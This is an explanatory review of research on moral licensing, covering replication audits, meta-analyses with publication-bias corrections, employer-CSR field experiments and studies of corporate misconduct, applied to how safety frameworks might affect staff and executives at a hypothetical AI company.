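| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8 per cent is two findings, one of which narrowly missed significance. The other, a clear success, came from an experiment on dishonest income reporting in which some participants had earned their money through a socially minded online platform. This setup is closer to working for a company with a mission than most licensing experiments are. But even if licensing did not exist, 25 tests would produce at least one significant licensing result about half the time.

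The five consistency results are much harder to attribute to chance. If there were no real effect, 25 tests would produce that many in one direction less than once in a thousand tries. Two of the results concerned environmental behaviour and three charitable giving. Two of the charity results aren't fully independent, because both came from Rotella and Barclay's 2020 paper, which originally reported no effect in either direction.

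The audit is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. The typical original study had a 59 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. A sample 2.5 times as large raises that chance to more than 90 per cent, so most of the original effects should have reappeared if they were real and as large as reported. But the typical original study had only an 11 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one the replication found, and the larger sample raises that to only about 20 per cent. Many of the null results could therefore have occurred even if the true average effect was 0.1 or 0.15.

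It is also unclear what an average across these studies would mean, because the behaviors they examined vary so much. The good acts included endorsing Barack Obama, buying an eco-friendly product and praying before being asked to donate. The later acts included hiring decisions, donations, luxury purchases and tax reports. Donnelly and colleagues recommend that researchers establish one reliable demonstration of licensing before extending it to new settings. They presented the audit in slides in October 2024, and no full paper appears to have followed by December 2026.

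### Publication bias and how researchers correct for it

Suppose moral licensing does not exist, and 100 teams each test it with 20 people per group. Two or three of them will get a significant licensing result by luck, each with an effect size (Cohen's d) above about 0.64. If journals publish only those results, a meta-analysis of the published papers would find a large average effect, even though the true effect is zero.

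Publication bias of this kind makes published large studies report much smaller effects than published small ones, because with 500 people per group, a chance result needs a d of only about 0.12 to be significant. Without bias, small studies would vary more but would not usually have a higher average effect.

One correction, called PET-PEESE, draws a line through that pattern. The researcher plots each study's effect size against its standard error, a measure of how imprecise it is, and fits a straight line:

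effect size = a + b × standard error

Small studies have large standard errors, so a positive slope b suggests that journals have left out small studies with weak results. The intercept a is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study, and it serves as the corrected average. If a differs significantly from zero, the researcher refits the line using the squared standard error, which gives a less biased estimate when a real effect exists.

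Another correction, a selection model, estimates how likely a non-significant study is to be published compared with a significant one. If non-significant studies look underrepresented, the model gives more weight to the ones included. Both methods can only infer what is missing from the available results, and they can give different answers for the same data.

### The meta-analyses

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing*, by Blanken and colleagues (2015), pooled 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 participants, and a study of that size with two equal groups would detect an effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time. The published studies also had larger effects than the unpublished ones, an early sign of publication bias.

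Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch (2017) found almost the same average, 0.32, from 106 effects. They reported that licensing varied with participants' cultural background and with the comparison group. They concluded that publication bias was not a serious concern, because it would take 4,531 unpublished null studies to make their result non-significant. Kuper and Bott point out that this calculation wrongly assumes the missing studies average zero. If the true effect is zero and journals have published the studies that came out positive by chance, the unpublished studies will average less than zero, and far fewer of them would be needed to make the result non-significant.

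Kuper and Bott also found several errors in the data behind the two meta-analyses. Both had reversed the sign of the results from Blanken's failed 2014 replications, so differences toward consistency counted as licensing. Blanken and colleagues had made the same mistake with Young's experiment on good memories and donations. Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch had entered two effect sizes above 3 for Mazar and Zhong's green shoppers, instead of about 0.5, because the original paper had mislabelled its standard errors as standard deviations.

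After fixing these errors and removing overlapping results, Kuper and Bott had 76 effects with an average of 0.27. Adjusting for publication bias reduced the average to −0.05 with PET-PEESE, which is indistinguishable from zero, and to 0.18 with a selection model, which is still significant. They thought −0.05 might be too low and 0.18 too high. The estimate from *Many Labs 3*, which does not depend on which results were published, falls between them at 0.15.

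Research on ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next, gives some reason to take the lower figure seriously. A meta-analysis of almost 200 studies estimated that effect at 0.62, but correcting the estimate with PET-PEESE reduced it to roughly zero. Two large replication projects later found no effect, as the correction had implied.

In 2024, Ferguson and colleagues analyzed a larger collection of 217 effects and 31,242 participants, which included studies of consistency. Licensing appeared reliably only when researchers measured bad things people might do afterwards, rather than good things they might fail to do. If this holds outside the laboratory, a safety credential would be more likely to ease a decision to cut a test short than one not to fund extra safety research. But the average effect in licensing studies was only 0.11 once foot-in-the-door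 experiments were excluded.

The next meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, appeared in July 2025. Rotella, Jung and colleagues combined 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, and found an average effect of 0.21 before correcting for publication bias. Published experiments averaged 0.26 and unpublished ones 0.02. To correct for the bias, they averaged 36 statistical models with different assumptions about whether an effect existed and how journals had selected results. Models that fitted the data better got more weight. The corrected average was −0.08, slightly in the direction of consistency.

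They also tested whether licensing depended on how ambiguous the later act was, or on whether it concerned the same issue as the good act. Coders rated each act on both, and neither made a significant difference. This counts against the theory that people license themselves mainly when their conduct has an innocent explanation, though the coders may not have seen the acts as the participants did.

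In *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026) write that the evidence on how people balance one moral decision against the next is still mixed. They note that in some studies participants choose to do something questionable, while in others the experimenter assigns them to it.

### Whether licensing needs an audience

Rotella and Barclay failed to find licensing online in 2020. In the 2025 meta-analysis, they and two colleagues suggested that this could be because licensing depends on reputation and so needs an audience. Psychologists had moved many of their experiments from laboratories to websites, where participants usually answer alone, so the effect might be real but not appear in the newer studies.

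To test this, two coders sorted the experiments by how closely participants were observed. They agreed almost perfectly, though 35 studies gave too little information to be classified.

| Observation | What it meant | Average before correction | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Participants were alone, in a laboratory or online, or did not know that anyone was watching | 0.13 | −0.02 |
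| Some or unclear | Other people were present but did not watch directly | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Explicit | Participants answered to the experimenter or knew that someone would see their answers | 0.65 | 0.51 |

*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* reports an effect size of −0.01 for unobserved participants in its summary and −0.02 in its detailed results. The two sizes are practically the same, but the paper calls the evidence against licensing moderate in the summary and weak in the detailed results. For explicitly observed participants, the data were about nine times as likely if licensing exists as if it doesn't.

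This is the best evidence for licensing in the recent literature, but it rests on 11 effects from 546 participants. That is about 50 people per effect, or 25 per group, while detecting an effect of 0.51 would take about 60 per group. Small studies are especially vulnerable to publication bias, and 11 effects provide little data for correcting it. The 95 per cent interval for the 0.51 estimate runs from 0.00 to 0.79. When Rotella and colleagues changed the starting assumptions of their models, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and in one of six versions the evidence no longer favoured licensing.

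The comparison is also only correlational, because nobody randomly assigned the 115 experiments to be watched or unwatched. Experiments in which participants answer to a person may also use different tasks, attract different volunteers or come from different laboratories. Explicit observation still predicted larger effects after Rotella and colleagues controlled for whether the study was online, whether it was published, how it produced the licence and what it used as a comparison. But 11 effects are too few to separate observation from everything else that might go with it. The few experiments that varied observation directly have had conflicting results.

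A better test would give people either a credential or a neutral task, and have half of each group answer in front of someone. It would need about 120 people in each of the four groups, or 480 in all, to detect the difference between an effect of 0.51 when people are watched and zero when they are not. That is nearly as many people as took part in all the explicitly observed studies combined.

Even if observation matters, the lack of an audience can't easily explain all the failed retests. Blanken and colleagues ran their first two retests in a laboratory, as Sachdeva had, with an experimenter who showed each participant to a desk. In the charity version, participants expected the experimenter to email them later about their pledge. The students sat apart and wrote their answers on paper, so the coders might not have counted this as explicit observation, but the original studies used almost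 the same procedure.

The observation theory applies better to the audit by Donnelly and colleagues, because every replication in it was online. Some of the original studies probably took place in front of an experimenter, and moving those online could have removed the effect. But the team only chose studies that could run as online surveys, so other original studies may also have had no audience. The theory predicts almost no licensing in those. Since 73 per cent of the original findings showed licensing, publication bias or luck would still have to explain many of them.

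The lack of an audience also does not by itself explain why a fifth of the replications showed consistency. People may feel both pressures at once, so that removing the audience removes the licence and leaves only the wish to be consistent. That would explain the result, but the audit did not test it. The replication that narrowly missed significance for licensing also fits the audience explanation poorly, because it repeated a study in which Greene and Low had found licensing only when the later misdeed was private.

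The retest by Xiao and colleagues fits the observation theory better. Their participants were online and, as they acknowledge, had little reason to worry about their reputations. *Revisiting moral licensing* (Chambers, 2023), the editor's published assessment of their plan, had listed an in-person study alongside the online one among the points for them to consider. An audience might have produced licensing in the race scenario, but the lack of one less easily explains such a strong reversal in the gender scenario.

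### What this would mean for executives

If licensing depends on an audience, the average online experiment understates the risk at an AI company. A chief executive announces a release in front of staff, customers, rivals and journalists, many of whom know about the company's safety framework. The relevant estimate would then be 0.51 rather than one near zero. At that size, a person with a good record would behave worse than a person without one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. With the *Many Labs 3* estimate of 0.15, the figure would be 54.

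An AI executive's audience differs from the one in the experiments. In most of those, the observer had just met the participant, knew little about them beyond the good act, and had no stake in what they did next. The executive's audience has years of other evidence, and some of its members want to find fault. Rotella and colleagues suggest that people with a good reputation behave only slightly worse, staying within what observers will overlook. If that is right, a safety credential might help an executive get away with shortening an optional test or describing a weak result generously. It would help much less if the executive openly broke a published promise, because the same audience could cite the promise as evidence of hypocrisy.

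The observation theory is also consistent with companies behaving better when more people are watching. The 0.51 figure compares people with and without a credential when both are being watched. Being watched generally makes people more cooperative, so an executive could take some licence from a strong safety reputation and still act more carefully in public than in private.

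## Experiments on employers' good works and stated values

Most people at an AI company did not earn its safety credentials themselves, so any licence they take from those credentials would be vicarious. Researchers have tested how an employer's good works and stated values affect its workers, sometimes in field experiments, where people do real paid work without knowing they are in a study.

### Paid workers and a charitable employer

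In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning good works beyond what the law requires. When told about the CSR, 24 per cent more workers shirked their main task. For example, if 20 workers in 100 would have shirked anyway, about 25 would do so when the employer gave to charity. List and Momeni interpret this as moral licensing.

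Their 2017 working paper had reported a 20 per cent rise in cheating among more than 3,000 workers. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid part of the wage in advance to make cheating tempting. Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* adds that the workers transcribed short German texts. They got 10 per cent of the fee at the start and the rest when they finished or declared a text illegible. A dishonest worker could keep the advance and leave, or call a readable text illegible and collect the full fee.

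Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found the opposite among 697 workers on the same website. Posing as an eyewear company, they paid each worker to call five numbers and either conduct a short survey or leave a voicemail. They secretly owned the numbers and left every call unanswered, so they knew which workers had left messages. Some workers read that the company gave glasses to a child in need for every pair it sold, while others read that customers got a second pair free. Some workers in each group also signed an honour code promising to report their calls honestly.

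Workers misreported an average of 2.5 of the five calls. Having a charitable employer reduced misreporting by 0.65 calls when there was no honour code, and the honour code reduced it by 0.54 calls when the employer was not charitable. Averaged over all workers, the reductions were 0.37 calls for the charity and 0.28 for the honour code, though the latter could be due to chance. Using both measures reduced misreporting little more than using one. Neither measure affected a bolder kind of cheating, in which workers invented survey answers to claim a bonus of 25 cents each.

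The call-count result comes only from that working paper. Burbano and Chiles (2021), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, published a new, larger experiment without an honour code. In it, 3,907 workers copied information into contact forms on five interior designers' websites, which the researchers again controlled, and could earn bonuses by phoning the designers. Some workers read that the employer gave 5 per cent of its profits to the community and the environment, others read that it tried to be honest, ethical and fair, and a third group read neither message. About half of each group also read that the employer would check 5 per cent of jobs at random.

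| What workers read | Skipped at least one form | Claimed at least one false bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 22.0% | 10.7% |
| Ethical values | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| Charitable giving | 18.8% | 8.7% |
| Random checks | 19.8% | 6.9% |
| Ethical values and random checks | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Charitable giving and random checks | 18.5% | 6.0% |

Every group that read a message cheated less than the group that read none, but chance could explain most of the gaps for the values messages on their own. After adjusting for differences among workers, Burbano and Chiles estimated that the charity message cut the share of workers who skipped forms by about five percentage points, and that each values message cut false bonus claims by about three. Some of those adjustments are questionable. One was for how long each worker took, which may have distorted the estimate because skipping forms makes the job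 shorter.

The experiment is stronger evidence against licensing than for consistency. A 24 per cent rise like the one List and Momeni found would have taken the share of workers skipping forms from 22 to about 27 per cent. The share among workers with the charitable employer was 18.8 per cent, and the gap between that and 27 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the results may differ

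The most obvious difference is who got credit for the donation. Burbano and Chiles point out that the main results in List and Momeni's working paper were statistically significant only when workers read that the employer was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". Chicago Booth reports that this phrase raised the number of cheaters by 30 per cent compared with the control group. This fits the idea that people feel licensed to misbehave mainly by good deeds they see as their own. It doesn't prove that the phrase mattered, because one result can reach significance while a similar one narrowly misses it.

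Burbano and Chiles also surveyed about 200 full-time American employees, who imagined doing the eyewear job. Those who learned that the employer gave glasses away were no more likely to say that they themselves were doing good by working there. Among people who believed the employer was doing good, learning about the donations made them feel worse about lying to the employer, which seemed to partly explain why they said they were less willing to misreport. Ordinary corporate charity may therefore give employees little moral credit of their own, but some reason to treat the employer decently.

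The results were different for the workers' own good deeds. In the 2021 experiment, people who said they volunteered and donated more than others were about three percentage points more likely to skip forms and four points more likely to claim false bonuses. To check whether cheats had exaggerated their charity afterwards to feel better, Burbano and Chiles surveyed the same workers four months later under another employer's name. Half replied, and their answers showed the same pattern. The workers' good deeds may have licensed their cheating, but people who lie about their work may also lie about how much they give to charity.

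The two experiments also gave workers different ways to cheat. List and Momeni's workers could call a blurred German text illegible and half believe it, while the other team's workers could report phone calls they knew they had never made. If people take a moral licence more easily when their conduct has an innocent explanation, List and Momeni's job was more likely to produce licensing. According to Nautilus, the employer also donated to UNICEF for every text a worker marked illegible, so this kind of cheating did not reduce the donation.

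Money may also have mattered. In another of List and Momeni's experiments, which Chicago Booth describes, the employer cut wages and put the money into CSR. Cheating rose by 25 per cent when 5 per cent of the wage went to the cause, and by 53 per cent when 29 per cent did. This seems to support moral credits, since a larger good deed should earn a larger licence, but people who lost nearly a third of their pay may have cheated because they felt underpaid. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with workers who took the same pay cut without any donation.

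Workers may also react to what they think the employer's motives are. In Burbano and Chiles's survey, the charity message lowered the stated likelihood of misreporting among people who agreed that the employer was doing good, and raised it among those who disagreed. People gave their opinion of the employer after saying how likely they were to misreport, so some may have criticised the employer to justify their answer.

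Cassar and Meier (2017), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, tested suspicion about motives more directly. They hired about 3,000 temporary workers to write slogans for a pharmaceutical distributor, then offered them an optional second round. According to Chicago Booth, 61 per cent completed it when the company made no donation, and 52 per cent when it gave to Doctors Without Borders. Even fewer did so when the donation depended on the extra slogans. Workers also thought better of a company that simply gave than of one that gave after market research had shown a business benefit. Yet Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made online workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who already cared about helping others.

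The same safety framework can look sincere to one employee of an AI company and like marketing to another. An employee who thinks it is marketing might become cynical and take less care over safety work. To an outside observer, this would look like moral licensing, because the company's good works would come before worse conduct by its staff, but the employee would not feel morally secure.

### Whether the work feels meaningful

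People's attitudes to their jobs may also affect how they respond to an employer's good works. In *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, Ong and colleagues predicted that people who found their work meaningful would follow their employer's good example, while people who did not would feel that the employer had done their share for them. The researchers tested this in two surveys and an experiment.

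The experiment used 240 workers on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon owns. Half read about Amazon's environmental and charitable work, and half about its success in retail. To make the work feel significant, some then read a researcher's account of how Mechanical Turk workers had helped make discoveries that improved people's lives. Others read about a worker who had earned useful extra income. Everyone then said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity.

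| Story about the work | Read about Amazon's retail success | Read about Amazon's good works |
|---|---|---|
| It helps other people | $11.26 | $16.29 |
| It helps the worker | $13.83 | $11.40 |

The increase of about $5 in the first row was statistically significant, but the fall of about $2.50 in the second was not. A second study surveyed 152 working adults about their employers, their sense of calling, their volunteering and their donations. A third asked 215 employees about their work, and asked their supervisors how much those employees helped colleagues. In all three studies, the effect of a responsible employer depended significantly on how meaningful the work was, but none found a significant licensing effect among people whose work meant little to them.

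Ong and colleagues then pooled the three studies. Among people with meaningful work, the correlation between having a responsible employer and helpful behaviour was 0.13 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.20). Among people with less meaningful work, it was −0.08 (−0.16 to just below zero). These studies therefore support the claim that the meaningfulness of people's work affects how they respond to an employer's good works, but only weakly support the claim that people with less meaningful work treat those good works as a licence to help less.

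If the pattern is real, licensing at an AI company should appear mainly among staff who treat the work as just a job, whereas vicarious licensing predicts it among those who identify most with the company. Some staff may also care about the mission without finding their own tasks meaningful, such as an engineer who spends all day on billing software.

Workers in the field experiments learned about the employer's values only after taking the job, so the experiments do not measure how a mission affects who applies. Burbano and Chiles chose this order to exclude that effect. AI companies, however, advertise their missions, which can attract different people. Chicago Booth describes a study by Hedblom, Hickman and List, who set up a data-collection firm and hired 170 part-time workers. Mentioning in job advertisements that the work would help underprivileged children attracted 26 per cent more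 interest, nearly as much as raising hourly pay from $11 to $15 did. The people hired through those advertisements were also more productive. A company with a safety mission might therefore have more careful staff than its rivals, even if working there made each of them slightly less careful.

### Declared values and formal policies

A safety framework is closer to a workplace policy than to a charitable gift, since it sets out how the organisation will make decisions. In *The Paradox of Meritocracy in Organizations*, Castilla and Benard (2010) tested whether stating such a policy can make people less likely to follow it. In three experiments, 445 people with managerial experience read employee profiles and recommended bonuses, promotions and dismissals. When the company's stated values emphasised rewarding merit, participants gave a man a larger bonus than an equally qualified woman.

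Moral credentials could explain this result, since a manager at a company that declares itself fair may feel less need to check their own judgement for bias. But Castilla and Benard did not show that participants felt morally secure. The statement might instead have made them trust their first impressions, or brought stereotypes about men and women to mind by making them think about individual achievement.

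In Burbano and Chiles's experiment, by contrast, workers were, if anything, more honest when the employer's message described it as honest and fair. They knew exactly what honesty required, which was to fill in the forms. A manager dividing a bonus pool has no such clear test and can favour one employee while sincerely believing that the decision follows company policy.

Across six experiments in *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser et al., 2013), White people and men thought that a company treated minorities and women more fairly if it had a diversity policy, training programme or award, even when they had evidence that it had treated those groups unfairly. These measures also made them less sensitive to discrimination and harsher towards people who complained about it. The participants were judging a company rather than acting for it, so the experiments don't show people licensing their own conduct,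 but the effect could remove a check on someone else's. If colleagues assume that a company with a policy must be following it, an employee who reports a problem has to overcome that assumption.

In a related experiment, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing advisers' conflict of interest left the people they advised worse off. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had looked at it closely. On average, advisers suggested about $16.50 when they earned more for accurate estimates, about $20 when they earned more for high estimates and the estimators didn't know, and about $24 when the estimators did know. Disclosure made estimators discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

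An adviser might have felt that exaggerating was fair once the estimator had been warned, which would be a form of moral licensing. Advisers could also have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount what they said. The average suggestions don't distinguish between these motives, and the same adviser could have had both.

Disclosure can also deter advisers from accepting conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, so that they could say they had none. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice, so disclosure could affect only how they behaved once the conflict existed.

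Burbano and Chiles chose an honour code as their benchmark partly because Shu and colleagues (2012) had reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The journal retracted that paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in its insurance experiment. The retraction leaves less reason to assume that a signature reliably makes people honest, though it doesn't affect Burbano and Chiles's own data.

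### When a safety framework replaces scrutiny and when it acts as a pledge

A written policy can replace scrutiny when people treat its existence as evidence that someone has already checked. If the framework at Alder, the invented AI company from the earlier example, says only that the company "takes a rigorous approach to risk", an engineer who sees an odd test result may assume someone has already looked into it, and the chief executive may assume the engineer has. Kaiser's experiments suggest that their colleagues would be slow to question these assumptions, and Castilla and Benard's suggest that a general statement offers little protection when the decision depends on judgement.

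The same framework is more likely to act as a pledge if it names a person, an act and a deadline. Alder could require the chief executive to sign a statement before each release saying "I have read the results of all four weeks of tests". The chief executive would then have to lie outright to approve a release after only two weeks of tests.

The timing of disclosure matters too. If Alder decides to release on Thursday and then publishes a note saying that two weeks of tests remain, the chief executive may feel that customers have had fair warning. Cain's experiment suggests that customers would not allow enough for the missing tests. If the chief executive knows from the start that Alder must publish the reason for any exception, Alder can avoid an embarrassing disclosure by finishing the tests. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers similarly avoided having a conflict of interest to disclose when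 they could still refuse it.

Burbano and Chiles found some evidence that outside checks make staff feel less trusted, which a company might worry would weaken its pledge. When workers knew about the random checks, 72.3 per cent agreed that the employer trusted its workers, compared with 78.1 per cent otherwise, and the values messages added little. But workers who received a values message and knew about the checks cheated slightly less, on both the forms and the bonuses, than those who received the same message alone. Losing some of the pledge's effect would be a poor reason for Alder to refuse an audit.

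Compulsory safety work could cause a different problem by making staff feel entitled to misbehave. Chicago Booth describes research by Yam, Klotz, He and Reynolds on employees in China and the United States who helped colleagues beyond what their jobs required. Those who helped because the company pressured them felt more entitled, and were then more likely to report committing small misdeeds such as taking office property. Employees who helped for their own reasons did not feel more entitled. If this applies to safety work, staff who complete a long checklist only because the framework demands it might feel they have earned a shortcut elsewhere. Explaining what each test is for might help, although the study did not test that.

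### Misconduct that hurts the employer and misconduct that helps it

In both teams' field experiments, the misconduct hurt the employer, because workers took money for transcriptions, calls or forms they had not done. An AI company releases a model early to gain customers or revenue, and any harm falls mainly on other people. An employer's good works could therefore have opposite effects on the two kinds of conduct.

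Burbano and Chiles limited their theory to misconduct that damages the firm. They argued that workers who share an employer's values support its interests and become less willing to cheat it. At Alder, an employee with the same loyalty might support an early release because it would help the company beat its rival. Management researchers call wrongdoing meant to help an employer unethical pro-organizational behaviour, and Umphress and Bingham argued in 2011 that strong identification with the employer can encourage it. Shared values would discourage the early release only if employees felt more loyal to the safety mission than to the company's success. These loyalties are hard to separate under the mission argument, in which commercial success is a means of making AI safer.

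The field experiments apply more directly to staff who carry out safety work. A tester at Alder who marks a test as complete without running it is shirking, like a worker who skips a website form. This cheats the company and may also endanger the public. Burbano and Chiles's results suggest that testers would be slightly less likely to do this at a company with good values, but List and Momeni's suggest that they would be more likely to do it if managers kept telling them that they personally were making the world safer.

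Executives are more like the advisers in the coin experiment, who gained by giving bad advice that hurt someone else. But those advisers had no reputation to protect, while an executive who misleads customers about a model's tests will need them to believe the next announcement.

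## Studies of misconduct in responsible firms and charities

Researchers can't assign good records to some chief executives and not others, so they study what companies have done. They score a firm's corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as donations or cuts in pollution, and separately score the harm it did. If executives take moral licence from good works, a firm should do more harm after a series of good works than it would have done otherwise.

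### Fortune 500 firms and their chief executives

*License to Ill* (Ormiston and Wong, 2013) followed 49 Fortune 500 firms from 1996 to 2002. Firms that had done more corporate social responsibility work later did more to harm employees, communities and other stakeholders. A university news release of the same title (Nealon, 2013) gives the ratio as roughly one harmful action for every five good ones.

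Ormiston and Wong started from the 2002 Fortune 500 list and kept firms, such as IBM, Nike and Pepsi, whose chief executives were covered in at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words each. They assessed each executive's moral identity symbolization, meaning how much they publicly display their morality. CSR predicted later harm more strongly under executives who scored high on this measure. The link was not significant under those who scored low, according to Bouzzine and Lueg (2022), in *CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*. Ormiston and Wong suspected that executives who want to look moral don't always hold the values they display, and so find it easier to use good works as a licence.

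The five-to-one ratio is an average trend across firms, and doesn't mean that any executive keeps such a tally. Forty-nine firms is also a small sample for comparing types of executive. Firms with famous leaders are unusual, since journalists look for both their good works and their scandals.

Reviews of this research can make the evidence look broader than it is. Feldmann, Halfina and colleagues (2022), in *Moral licensing and corporate social responsibility*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2021 and found only 14 relevant ones. For evidence that CSR leads to misconduct, they relied mainly on Ormiston and Wong's study and List and Momeni's experiment with online workers. Bouzzine and Lueg relied on the same two studies.

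Writers on the subject often also cite well-known scandals. Nealon mentions that Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, announced in 2008 that the company's safety record was among the best in its industry. BP was running safety training at the time. In 2010 its managers missed warning signs before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed 11 people. This is closer to an AI company's situation than most examples, because BP's good record concerned safety. But people remember the case because it ended in disaster, and nobody has counted the companies that praised their own safety record and then had no major accident.

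### Later tests of the same idea

Perkins, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion to Ormiston and Wong in a much larger study, *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*. They inferred a target for each firm's social performance from its own past scores and those of its peers. Firms that beat their target then did fewer good works and more harm, while those that missed it did more good works and less harm, a response psychologists call moral cleansing.

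*Supplementary Document to “Managerial Moral Self-Regulation”* gives results for 7,412 firm-years (one firm in one year). When the researchers based the target only on peers, each point above the target predicted a rise of 0.42 points in the firm's harm score over the next year and a fall of 0.12 points in its good-works score. When they based it on the firm's own past, each point predicted a rise of 0.25 points in the harm score and a fall of 0.06 points in the good-works score.

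Luck could produce much of this pattern. A firm's score depends partly on accidents of timing, such as whether a lawsuit reaches the news in December or January, so an unusually good year tends to come before a worse one even if nobody feels licensed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The researchers repeated the analysis with RepRisk, an index based on reports of social and environmental problems. For each point by which a firm's risk score was better than expected, the score worsened by about 1.06 points the next year. The typical firm therefore returned to roughly its expected level, as it would if the good year had been luck.

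Other results are harder to explain by luck. The pattern was stronger under chief executives who valued achievement and control, although for harm this difference was only marginally significant. It was weaker in firms where short-term investors held more of the shares. Perkins and colleagues think such investors leave executives less freedom to act on moral feelings. If pressure for quick profits had caused the extra harm, the pattern would probably have been stronger in those firms.

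The researchers also ran experiments with managers. Those who learned that their firm had beaten its social target thought better of the firm and then of themselves, and this change statistically accounted for part of what they chose to do next. This is direct evidence for vicarious licensing, but it comes from set decision tasks rather than decisions about real budgets.

Bouwman and Indriawan (2025), in *Moral Licensing at the Top*, tested whether chief executives can personally acquire a moral licence. They compared 239 American chief executives who won prestigious awards, from organisations such as Forbes and Ernst & Young, with others who did not. After the award, the estimated cost of the firm's air pollution rose by about 14 per cent relative to other firms. The estimated rise was 53 per cent under a different method, designed for awards given in different years. The effect was larger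 when shares made up more of the executive's pay.

These awards were all for business success, not environmental performance. Bouwman and Indriawan argue that success also gives leaders a kind of moral credit. But winning a business award isn't a good deed, and an executive who has just won one may instead become overconfident or feel entitled to special treatment. If the result is sound, a celebrated AI executive might take more risks after any success, whether or not the company had a reputation for safety.

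### Companies that signed a public promise

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives of large American companies, announced that corporations should serve employees, communities and the environment as well as shareholders. The statement had 181 signatories. It was a promise with no means of enforcement, so it resembles the voluntary promises in an AI company's charter or safety framework more than a donation does.

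Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 publicly traded signatories with 3,961 other firms. They gave more weight to the firms that most resembled the signatories, so the two groups matched on size, growth, profitability and several other financial measures. They looked up violations of federal law in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement.

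In a given year, roughly 65 per cent of signatories had at least one violation, compared with 44 per cent of their peers, a gap of 21 percentage points. The gap was 14 points for labour violations and 11 for environmental ones. Signatories also emitted more carbon per dollar of revenue and spent 4.4 times as much on lobbying. But they were no more likely to have paid a major settlement over wages or discrimination, or to have faced a penalty or settlement for misleading investors. Many of the violations in the main count were probably small, since the median fine for breaking workplace safety rules is under $10,000.

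If signing had licensed misconduct, the gap should have grown after August 2019, but Raghunandan and Rajgopal found no significant change in either direction. Their study is still good evidence that the statement didn't describe how the signatories already behaved. Companies with poor records may have had more reason to sign. The researchers suggest that some may have wanted to distract regulators, though they could not test this.

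Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, studied the same statement and reached a more favourable conclusion. In 2019 and again in 2021, signatories scored higher than other companies on commercial ratings of how they treated employees, communities and the environment. For employees and communities, signing also predicted further improvement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were slightly more likely to end their business in Russia. Dammann and Lawrence argue that chief executives who sign risk public shaming if they later contradict the statement, so those who don't share its values are less likely to sign.

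The two studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found higher ratings among signatories, but they had shown in earlier research that such ratings rise with how much a company discloses and don't correlate with its violations. This weakens the favourable evidence, except for the withdrawals from Russia, which were actual conduct.

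A comparison of AI companies could go wrong in the same way. Scoring companies on their published safety policies would favour those that publish the most. Counting reported incidents would penalise companies that have many users or that investigate and report their own failures. The same company could rank as the most careful or the least careful depending on the measure.

### Size, scrutiny and insurance

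Suppose every ten factories produce two community projects and one safety violation a year. A firm with 100 factories will have 20 projects and ten violations, and a firm with ten factories will have two projects and one violation. A researcher who ignored size would find that firms with more projects also have more violations, although the projects don't cause the violations or the reverse.

Ormiston and Wong controlled for firm size, but firms of similar size can still differ in complexity. Kotchen and Moon (2011), in *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, cite research by Strike, Gao and Bansal which found that American companies that had expanded into more countries did more good and more harm. Bouzzine and Lueg point out that large and complicated firms are also harder to monitor internally. Journalists and regulators, however, watch these firms more closely.

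An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users will probably have both a larger safety team and more incidents than one with a few thousand. Dividing incidents by users would help, but not if one company looks harder for problems than another.

Kotchen and Moon tested whether companies do good to make up for harm. They used ratings of about 2,900 American companies from 1991 to 2005, which counted good and harmful conduct separately. They compared each company with itself over time and found that when its harm score rose by one standard deviation, its good-works score rose by about 0.10 standard deviations the following year.

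The effect was stronger in some industries that attract public attention, such as car making and banking. When critics objected to how a company was run, for example to its executive pay, the company tended to do more good in other areas instead of reforming its management. This looks more like protecting a reputation than acting out of guilt, though a company could do both.

The order of events is hard to establish from such data. Kotchen and Moon got similar results when they compared good works and harm within the same year. If a company that keeps causing harm also keeps doing good to make up for it, a researcher who starts with a year of good works will find harm afterwards and may conclude that the good works licensed it.

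A company that expects trouble may do good beforehand as insurance, hoping the public will forgive it more easily. Kotchen and Moon cite a paper by Minor that supports this idea. They also cite a study by Muller and Kräussl, which found that after Hurricane Katrina, companies with poor social reputations lost more stock market value and were more likely to donate to the relief effort.

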